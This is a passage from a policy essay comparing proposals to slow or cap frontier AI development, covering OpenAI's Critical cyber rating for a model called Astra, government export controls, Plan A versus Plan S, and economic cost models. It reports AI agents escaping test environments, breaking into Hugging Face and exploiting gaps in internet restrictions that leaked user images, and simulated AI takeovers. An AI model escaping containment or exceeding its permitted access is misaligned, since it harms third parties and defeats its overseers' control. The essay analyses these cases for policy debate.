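### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also dates from 2023, and its highest rating is "Critical". According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), a model is rated Critical in hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, because a misaligned model could cause damage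 from inside the company.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, tightened the security of its weights and monitored every run in which the model acted as an agent. It halted any work on Astra that did not meet these controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

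OpenAI did not confirm the rating until 1 September. In *Path to Astra*, the company named Astra as its first Critical model and said the safeguards had to stop malicious users from developing new exploits for hardened critical systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety documentation for the release, is dated 3 September. OpenAI limited access to the strongest hacking features at launch, and acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

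OpenAI responded quickly compared with the months of uncertainty over Anthropic's research threshold. It acted on a suspicion 25 days before it was sure, and it restricted development as well as sales. This case is evidence against the view that companies will always explain away a bad test result.

The first serious harm, however, came from AI rated below the tripwire. In the three weeks before the announcement, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times and once broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and every earlier OpenAI model was rated a level below Critical. The agents were running with safeguards deliberately lowered, and OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training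 after the incident, including training related to Astra and later versions. The incident led to that pause, whereas a tripwire is meant to make a company act before anything goes wrong.

The episode also shows that even the highest rating only requires better safeguards, and that work resumes once OpenAI judges that it has them. Less than four weeks passed between the first suspicion and the system card. This rule may be sensible for hacking, since defenders benefit from a capable model and a bad release is damaging but survivable. It would not suit an AI able to take control, because a single failure of the safeguards could be irreversible.

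### Fast restrictions on release

Anthropic had restricted a model over its hacking ability four months before OpenAI did. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale and gave it to selected organizations to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. A June review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The restriction lasted about two months, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

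Three days after that launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses this alongside a June executive order that asks companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

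These cases show that governments can move much faster than the four months allowed for enforcement in the previous section's example. The Commerce Department didn't need a new law or an international agreement, but it had an easy target in a single American company selling a known product from data centers that the company controls. Outsiders also can't tell what sign of danger would trigger another order. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A secret trigger may still prevent harm, but developers can't plan around it and other countries have no reason to trust it.

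Both actions restricted release but not training. Restricting release is enough when the danger comes from customers, as with most hacking and biological misuse, but it does much less about a model that its own developer can't control. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

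### Promises to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to talk about slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that the companies could coordinate, and that Altman soon said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that "pacing" did not mean stopping.

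In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training itself, putting off pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key paragraph. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than another 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

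The six-week delay is a real sacrifice and goes further than anything the version 3.4 appendix required, but it is tiny compared with what advocates of a low cap want. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, six weeks of growth is a factor of about 1.3, while a 500-fold gap is about two years and eight months of growth. Anthropic's leaders delayed because they decided they wanted a higher standard, not because a published tripwire required it, and they will decide when they have met that standard.

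Amodei doesn't want the kind of cap MIRI proposes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large and that safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. He also thinks the risk depends mostly on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and rejects the idea that building AI is a gamble with fixed odds.

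According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei would accept laws that either limit the computing power that goes into AI research and development or block the training and deployment of new models until they have matching safeguards. He prefers the second approach because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. This is a strong argument against a cap alone, under which a developer gains nothing by solving alignment. But the second approach rewards whoever satisfies the regulator, and if the available tests can't distinguish a safe model from one that has learned to look safe, companies will have an incentive to produce either.

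His proposed law would also slow the use of AI to build better AI. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. The difference suggests roughly how much longer a company is willing to wait if its competitors must wait too.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal that sounds more like a cap. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying TechCrunch, they suggested limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with a limit that would rise as the industry became more confident about safety. They argued that people might be unable to control even a fully aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They didn't explain who would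 enforce the limit.

It also needs a way to measure capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, another way of expressing a language model's loss. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing each word from 7.4 equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't fully reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures came from its own internal code, which nobody outside can check. Nobody knows what real-world ability a given perplexity implies, so a perplexity ceiling would be as arbitrary as a FLOP ceiling and harder to inspect.

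OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, which put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. TechCrunch reported that the pause followed a series of security incidents. In one, an agent in training exploited a gap in its internet restrictions to reach public chatbot services, and users' images leaked as a result.

Taken at face value, the 2026 statements suggest that both leading companies would accept a slower pace if their rivals were bound to it. That makes a binding rule more realistic than it looked a year earlier, but the companies mean slower growth at the frontier, not a return to a level far below it. This condition also leaves them waiting for a way to verify what their rivals are doing.

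The nearest thing to a trigger is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, an unfavorable audit would not in itself oblige any company to stop training.

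## Stopping early compared with stopping near the threshold

When Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in 2026, neither proposed going back to smaller models. Many researchers who think a halt will become necessary want it to come late, when AI is more useful and the danger is easier to see. Advocates of a low cap want it now, because they doubt anyone could stop in time later. The evidence on this choice is thin and consists mostly of arguments, scenario exercises and forecasters' personal estimates.

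### The 2023 case for a conditional pause

In a 2023 series of online essays, several AI safety researchers debated an AI pause. One contributor proposed regulations that would stop developers from making models more capable once standardized tests showed a set level of danger, with some room for error. Developers could continue only after giving good evidence that the harm would not occur. The contributor preferred this to an immediate ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4.

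A later halt would give researchers stronger models to study. It might also last longer, because clearer evidence of danger should make governments more willing to keep it in place, so alignment researchers could have more time in total. It would probably attract wider support, because most people agree that nobody should build a very dangerous AI, and a conditional rule wouldn't require developers to give up anything they are already doing.

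The contributor conceded that a fixed limit is easier to explain and harder to game, but did not expect the leading companies to game a test-based rule in the short term. The contributor also thought that a permanent worldwide ban, covering research and chip design as well, might be the best outcome, and set it aside only because it seemed unrealistic, so the preference for a conditional pause was largely a judgment about politics.

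That judgment has held up only partly. Political will grew as models improved, and the US government restricted two models within days of a launch in 2026. But Anthropic rewrote its triggers as its models approached them, which is roughly what the contributor had expected companies not to do.

One reply in the debate was that governments act too slowly to wait for a warning. Talks on nuclear arms control take years to start and another three or four to produce a treaty. Governments could address much of this objection by negotiating the agreement in advance and leaving only the trigger for later. They would still have to agree on the trigger, and Anthropic could not settle on one even for itself.

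### Belrose's objections and the overhang

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued in the same debate that a pause would backfire. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and worked on theory that was mostly unproductive. Belrose expected a pause to bring back those conditions. One reader replied that the failure of the old theories doesn't show that the newer work is succeeding, since training a model to be polite may only teach it to play a nicer character.

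A halt today would differ from the situation in 2020 because researchers would keep the models they already have, which the MIRI draft explicitly allows. The choice now is between studying today's models for longer and studying the next ones sooner, and Belrose's history provides little evidence about which is better.

Her other main objection was that enforcing a worldwide moratorium would take something like a world government. If a moratorium did work, she put the chance of permanent tyranny at roughly 30% to 40%, against a 1% to 2% risk of extinction from a failure of alignment. On those numbers a moratorium is plainly a bad bet. That conclusion depends as much on the tyranny estimate as on the low extinction risk. Someone who accepted the tyranny estimate, and thought tyranny as bad as extinction, would reject a moratorium even if the extinction risk were 25%.

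Critics pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world government. The MIRI draft also relies on inspection by member states. But Belrose's worry applies more the longer a halt lasts, because inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers as training methods improve.

Belrose also raised the overhang objection. During a halt, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. If the halt then ends suddenly, developers can use all the accumulated chips and methods at once, and AI could improve much faster than it would have without a halt. Defenders of a pause reply that nobody proposes removing all limits at once, and that they want the halt to lead into permanent rules. This addresses a planned ending, but the objection still applies if the halt collapses. A halt could also cover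 chip production and research, which would keep the overhang small at a higher cost.

The contributor who favored a conditional pause thought overhang would be less of a problem later, because progress would have slowed by then. So far progress has sped up instead, with METR's time horizons doubling faster than in earlier years.

### Plan A and Plan S

*AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives a much more detailed comparison. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen are among its six authors (Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). *AI 2040* calls its recommendation Plan A and describes a shutdown, Plan S, as a serious alternative.

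Under the deal described in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would locate existing AI chips and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. The project thinks they could find 98.5% of the chips. Existing companies would go on training models there, under a capability limit that the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as good as the best human experts. Large numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment, while strict security and constant monitoring kept them from escaping. Developers would go further only once they were very confident it was safe, which takes about five more years in the scenario.

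Most of the improvement in AI under Plan A would come from more chips, while governments held back risky new methods. Both plans restrict research, but Plan A lets training compute grow, whereas the MIRI draft caps it far below present levels.

The version of Plan S that the project finds most attractive would halt capability growth for at least three to five years, then let it resume much more slowly than under Plan A. This version stops at the existing frontier, while a low cap would set the limit hundreds of times lower. Arguments for Plan S therefore support an early halt but not necessarily a low cap.

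### How long a deal would last

Eli Lifland, a forecaster on the project, prefers Plan A mainly because he doubts that any deal would last. He puts the chance that a deal collapses or is badly weakened within five years at 35% to 40%, with wide uncertainty. If that happened three years into Plan A, researchers would already have used improved AIs to make progress on alignment and to help governments make better decisions. Three years into Plan S, they would have gained the same time but had much less help from AI. Lifland also guesses that Plan S would be more likely to collapse, because the better AI available under Plan A could supply technology that makes a deal more stable, though he isn't confident.

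Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) that the project puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at roughly 48%. Combined with the middle of Lifland's range, this implies that a deal that survived five years would have only about a 17% chance of failing in the next five. Much of the danger would then come before Plan A's AIs had done most of their useful work, which weakens Lifland's argument somewhat.

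Suppose that a deal has a 37.5% chance of collapse, and that disaster follows a collapse 50% of the time under Plan S but only 30% of the time under Plan A. If nothing else could go wrong, the total risk of disaster would be about 19% under Plan S and 11% under Plan A. But under Plan A, regulators might also approve a dangerous model while the deal was still working. In this example, Plan A is safer only if the chance of that mistake is below about 8%.

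Kokotajlo considers that mistake the most likely way for Plan A to fail. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he estimates the overall risk of catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. He says anyone who is really afraid of regulators getting it wrong should choose Plan S. He would consider switching to Plan S himself if he became convinced that stable deals could last for decades.

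Some past international restrictions have lasted and others have not. Alexander cites the START and New START nuclear treaties, which lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let the arrangement lapse in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. Supporters of Plan S point to the long-standing restrictions on human cloning. Cloning was never expected to bring profits or military power on the scale of AI, so arms control is probably the better comparison, and its record is mixed.

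The value of a long halt also depends on what people do with it. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a huge workforce of trustworthy human-level AIs might do it in a few years. Critics answer that the skills AI is gaining are not the ones alignment research lacks. In a discussion AI Futures Project hosted about the scenario, one reader suggested using the extra time to raise human intelligence. A defender of Plan A replied that this was almost impossible on a large scale within 30 years.

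In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that the case for Plan A depends on alignment being hard enough to require such a plan but easy enough to solve before the deal collapses. If alignment would take 50 years even with help from expert-level AI, training AI to that level adds danger without solving alignment in time.

### A simulated compute limit

The project has also run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the United States and China ready to agree to something like Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours, these went much better on average than those that began with a race.

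In roughly two of the ten, the players limited the compute used for AI development but did not require companies to reveal how they used it. They kept tightening the limit, so few people could work with the AIs, and alignment research made little progress over several years. A new US administration then lifted the restrictions. Developers rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over.

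These games are the closest any simulation has come so far to modelling a low training cap that later collapses. They are weak evidence, because there were only a couple of them and the person playing the AIs decides whether the AIs are misaligned, so the players' expectations largely determine the result. But they illustrate a plausible failure, in which a cap provides extra time and nobody uses it well. To avoid this, supporters of a low cap would need to fund alignment research and keep existing models available to the researchers.

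### Constant judgment and a natural stopping point

Lifland concedes that the opening phase of Plan S is simpler than Plan A and harder to get wrong. No new models are trained until there is a very strong consensus that doing so is safe. Under Plan A, regulators must repeatedly decide which models and methods are safe enough, while companies and investors expect progress to continue. Critics say that writing regulations for separating good safety arguments from bad ones is an unsolved problem. In 2026, METR and Anthropic had similar difficulty assessing the evidence about a single threshold.

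In the scenario's example of such a decision, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. The technique would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests, because a model could gain new abilities after passing them. China's regulators approve it and American regulators object, so the two countries' leaders bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban.

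*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would watch each other's chips but gives no procedure for deciding what anyone may do with them. A member of the project replied on its behalf, welcoming proposals for a better structure and arguing that even this loose arrangement would be better than no deal. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Plan A is better than Plan S.

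Another criticism is that Plan A passes a natural stopping point. Rivals can more easily keep to a limit that everyone recognizes without further negotiation, such as "no new frontier models". "Up to expert level, but no further" is much harder to maintain, because people will disagree about where expert level is and each step will look only slightly riskier than the last. The exact value of a low cap is arbitrary, but inspectors could at least tell when someone had exceeded it.

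Plan S only postpones these judgments because, as Lifland points out, anyone who wants to resume development will eventually have to decide what is safe. He thinks even a very stable halt should probably end within 30 to 100 years, because other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, would remain.

Belrose's fear of tyranny is a reason to prefer Plan S to Plan A. Plan A would let governments monitor data centers that much of the economy would eventually run through. Plan A's defender in the same exchange argued that it would still spread power more widely than an AI race would, but accepted that only Plan S could seriously be called less worrying on surveillance.

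### Davidson's objection to Plan A

Under Plan A, chips would accumulate for years while the deal held back the methods that could make full use of them. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson examines what would happen if the deal then broke down. In the scenario, total computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that. The project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster, so a hundred times as much would make it about 25 (5 × 5) times faster.

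| Year the deal breaks down | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Time for what would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

Rivals would have very little time to respond. The deal would also become less stable, because a government that feared a secret intelligence explosion elsewhere would be tempted to start its own first.

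The exact speed-ups are doubtful. In a LessWrong discussion of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, one reader objects that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week, more chips won't finish it in an hour. This is a good reason to doubt that developers could compress a year into a day, but Davidson's conclusion doesn't depend on a speed-up that large. Kokotajlo himself suggests that a project one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

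The objection matters most to people who are fairly optimistic about AI without a deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But Plan A could create a new danger if the risk was only 10% and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion. In the earlier example, a collapse would then be more dangerous under Plan A than under Plan S, and Plan A would lose its main advantage.

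The project proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. American data centers might be built in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and each country's chips would stop working without regular coded permission from the other. If the deal broke down, each side could disable what the other had built since the deal began.

Davidson doubts that governments would destroy a rival's chips to enforce the deal. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time a fast intelligence explosion could be nearly over. A government that attacked would expect to lose its own chips in return, along with a large part of its economy. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking, but here the same fear would discourage a government from enforcing the deal. The government would also have no clear signal to act on, such as a missile launch. Kokotajlo agrees that governments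 might be too afraid to act, but thinks the situation would still be better than racing without any deal.

Davidson leans towards starting with the opposite arrangement, freezing the supply of chips and letting methods improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved unsafe, but would find it very hard to scrap chips their economies already relied on. Kokotajlo considers Davidson's approach reasonable, but worries that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that new methods are more likely than larger models to break existing safety techniques. Both are unsure which is safer, and Davidson remains broadly sympathetic to Plan A.

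A low training cap has a similar weakness unless it comes with limits on chip production. The cap prevents large training runs, but the chips would still exist if the agreement failed, and the largest data centers could be back at the old frontier within days. However, developers would restart from today's models rather than from AI that already matched the best human experts.

### Whether stopping gets easier or harder

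Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, rejects the common view that the world should pause AI, but not yet, mainly because nobody can stop at exactly the right moment. Officials need time to agree, build an inspection system and enforce it, and models keep improving in the meantime. One commenter on her essay expects a treaty to take effect about two years after negotiators finish it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that delay alone would use up a hundredfold safety margin.

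Grace also argues that a halt now would make a later one easier, because governments would already have the systems for one and the public would have seen that stopping is possible. She doubts that society has a fixed amount of willingness to pause and should save it for the most useful moment. That reasoning makes sense for a single company with a lead of a few months, because its rivals will soon catch up, but it applies much less to an international halt.

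Some readers responded by citing Covid. Governments gained experience from lockdowns, but many people came to oppose them and might resist similar measures in another pandemic. A halt to large training runs would disrupt daily life far less, so the comparison isn't very close. Still, a halt that seemed pointless, or that let China catch up with the United States, could make people less willing to try again. One commenter thought an early pause was about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one.

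The US government's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests that a domestic halt might not take long. An international halt to training would need inspectors and the consent of other governments, so Grace's point about delay is much stronger there.

According to a follow-up to Grace's essay, stopping at human level would be harder than stopping earlier because so much money would be at stake. Companies would have to give up a product that could replace workers at lower cost, and they would lobby hard to continue. Kokotajlo puts the value of automating the whole economy at around $40 trillion a year. The same AI could also help small groups do research in secret, which would make a halt harder to enforce.

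According to the follow-up, job losses might make a halt easier by turning voters against AI. A halt would also let people keep using the models they already had, as in Plan A's pause at expert level, so companies would give up only the gains from going further, though those could still be enormous. If AI already did most paid work, governments and households would also depend on it for income, and might be less willing to risk upsetting the companies that supplied it. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, but waiting until human level means relying on the public backlash to be stronger than the commercial pressure.

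### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Several of these disputes rest on facts that researchers could investigate without training a more capable model:

| Disputed point | How to investigate it |
|---|---|
| How often a deal of this kind collapses | Choose a set of arms-control and technology agreements in advance, then count how many survived five and ten years |
| Whether stronger AI speeds up alignment research | Give similar research teams models from different years and compare their work on the same problems |
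| How much extra chips speed up AI research | Repeat past research projects with different amounts of compute |
| How quickly inspectors could detect cheating | Have one team hide a training run in a monitored data center while another looks for it |
| How long a halt takes to organize | Hold a short trial halt |

The survival of past agreements would be the easiest to study, and the answer could change the choice between the plans. In the earlier example, Plan A was safer if the chance of a regulatory mistake was below 8%. If the chance of collapse were 10% instead of 37.5%, that cutoff would fall to 2%. Past treaties covered very different technologies, so counting how many survived would give only a rough guide, but a better one than a personal estimate.

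People would still disagree about how bad permanent tyranny would be compared with extinction, which is a question of values. They would also disagree about whether a government would destroy much of its own economy to enforce a deal. That is a factual question, but a rehearsal can't reproduce the stakes. Plan A's most important assumption is that people could keep control of AI as capable as the best human experts, and researchers can test that fully only by building such AI.

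## The benefits a low limit would forgo

Any halt to AI development, early or late, delays any benefits the next models would have brought. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human labor would raise growth rates tenfold or more. If so, AI would eventually drive nearly all improvement in living standards, so stopping it would be much like stopping all technological progress.

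On this view, a cap of 10^24 FLOP gives up medicines, discoveries and income that people would certainly have had, and some of them will die for lack of a cure. In return, it protects them from a danger whose threshold is unknown and may be far above today's frontier. Advocates of a cap accept that it would sacrifice some benefits. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI among the drawbacks of their own agreement, along with costs to industry and financial markets. The loss grows with time, and they think the halt might have to last decades. One possible condition they give for lifting it is that alignment researchers have built a record, over years, of solving the problems they take on.

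Few people have tried to measure the loss. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much growth would slow if frontier training stopped but people could still fine-tune the best existing models and build better tools around them. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of this scenario, although the MIRI draft would create something close to it.

### What would stay legal

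The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, so businesses and hospitals would keep the current generation of general-purpose models but not get the next one.

Many specialized systems need far less compute than the cap allows. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 128 TPU v3 cores, according to its 2021 paper. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, that is about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which monitoring would begin.

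Newer biology models are larger. EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model ESM3 with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the limit. Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both could stay in use, but a bigger successor would need an exemption that either the United States or China could veto. Exemptions would sometimes be hard to grant, because a model that designs useful proteins might also help design toxins.

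So the certain loss is mainly new large general-purpose models, plus some large scientific ones, which is narrower than the comparison with electricity suggests. MIRI says the aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe.

### How quickly capability turns into welfare

A stronger model can do things that weaker ones can't, as the hacking tests of 2026 showed, but people may need years to turn a new ability into better lives. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that growth could slow at first, while organizations change how they work. Something similar happened with electricity and information technology.

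Drug development is a good example. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, which was in human trials in 2022. That was before OpenAI released GPT-4, so finding the drug didn't require a model of today's size. In 2025 researchers reported a Phase 2a trial in which 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on 60 mg once a day gained a little lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost some, but a trial that small and short is only an early step. A better model might have found a better drug, but patients would still have had to take it long enough to show whether it worked.

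The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues against a long delay, doubts that even AI just short of human level would quickly cut death rates by much, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach patients around the world (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026).

These delays weaken the objection in the short run. If trials and slow-changing organizations are the bottleneck, a slightly better model adds little, and people can still gain years of benefits from the models they already have. This argument is much weaker for AI that could run laboratories and companies itself. The largest benefits cited in the objection would come from such AI, which may also be close to the danger threshold.

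Forecasts of economic growth reflect the same uncertainty. Bove (2026), in a Fortune article on AI spending, cites a Penn Wharton projection that AI will add 1.5% to GDP over a decade and a Goldman Sachs estimate of productivity gains of up to three percentage points every year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites a lower figure from Daron Acemoglu, a productivity gain of 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

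Wachter and Wachter ask what would make the industry's spending worthwhile. Five technology companies invested $381 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026. To justify the investment projected for 2027, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold, which would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. With further jumps of the same size, the gain could reach 58 points. The spending is good evidence of what the companies expect, but they could be wrong. AI investment in 2026 is 2.4% of American GDP, well above the peak of about 1.5% in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when many investors lost heavily.

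A cap would forgo only the growth that needs larger training runs, and none of these forecasts separates that from the growth existing models could bring.

### What a pause might cost investors

Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) tries to make that separation. In its central case, an international agency imposes drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028, spending on training falls by 90%, and AI progress slows fivefold. The S&P 500 drops by 27.8%, or about $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6% a year later. Semiconductor companies lose 56% of their value and the leading AI labs 69%.

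The fall ranges from 19% to 36%, depending on how much of AI's value needs new training runs and how central AI is to the economy. A one-year pause gives a fall of 27.5% and a four-year pause gives 29.6%. The difference is probably small because investors in the model also expect regulation to slow progress after the pause, to half the unrestricted rate in the central case. The model assumes that investors would otherwise expect growth to climb to 30% a year by 2040, which is far above most forecasts. The limit in this scenario is roughly at the level of the best AI released in 2026, so a cap hundreds of times lower could cost more.

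Whether $20 trillion is too much depends on the value of reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head, or $34 trillion for about 340 million Americans. By that standard, a pause that cost $20 trillion would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.6 percentage points, even if no value were placed on anyone outside the United States. Bayesian Investor also estimates the present value of lost AI revenue to 2040 at $112 trillion. At that cost, the pause would have to cut the risk by 3.3 points. Both comparisons are rough because neither share prices nor revenue measure welfare well.

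Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, also calculated how much the country should spend each year on reducing the risk. Across 10 million simulations, with extinction risks between 0% and 2%, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. By the same reasoning, even if the danger is serious, an expensive low cap is a poor investment if it collapses or if better training methods soon offset its effect.

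### How much risk growth can justify

An earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a constant yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Another year of using it is worthwhile if

g > δ × v

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. If δ is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should go ahead. If δ is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop immediately.

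As people grow richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and need extra money less. When v reaches 10, even a 1% yearly risk is no longer worth taking. How soon that happens depends on γ, economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a total extinction risk of one in three. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

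Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings 10% growth permanently. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, first if AI brings only growth and then if it also halves the death rate. The row for 1.5 uses Jones's formula with that value, which *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* gives as typical of measurements.

| γ | Growth only | Growth and half the death rate |
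|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Wealth alone justifies little risk unless γ is close to 1. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because wellbeing then has a ceiling. Longer life justifies much more risk because it is the same kind of good that extinction destroys. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medicine. Jones assumes that medical advances halve the death rate, which is a strong assumption because it raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200.

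These limits apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while the risk can still be reduced. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model by adding the option of a pause. In August 2025 Houlden found an error in the code for the paper's results, and the corrected results favor a pause in some cases.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the danger, but his 2026 paper makes the most detailed argument against a long delay. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, considering only the length and quality of their own lives. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine.

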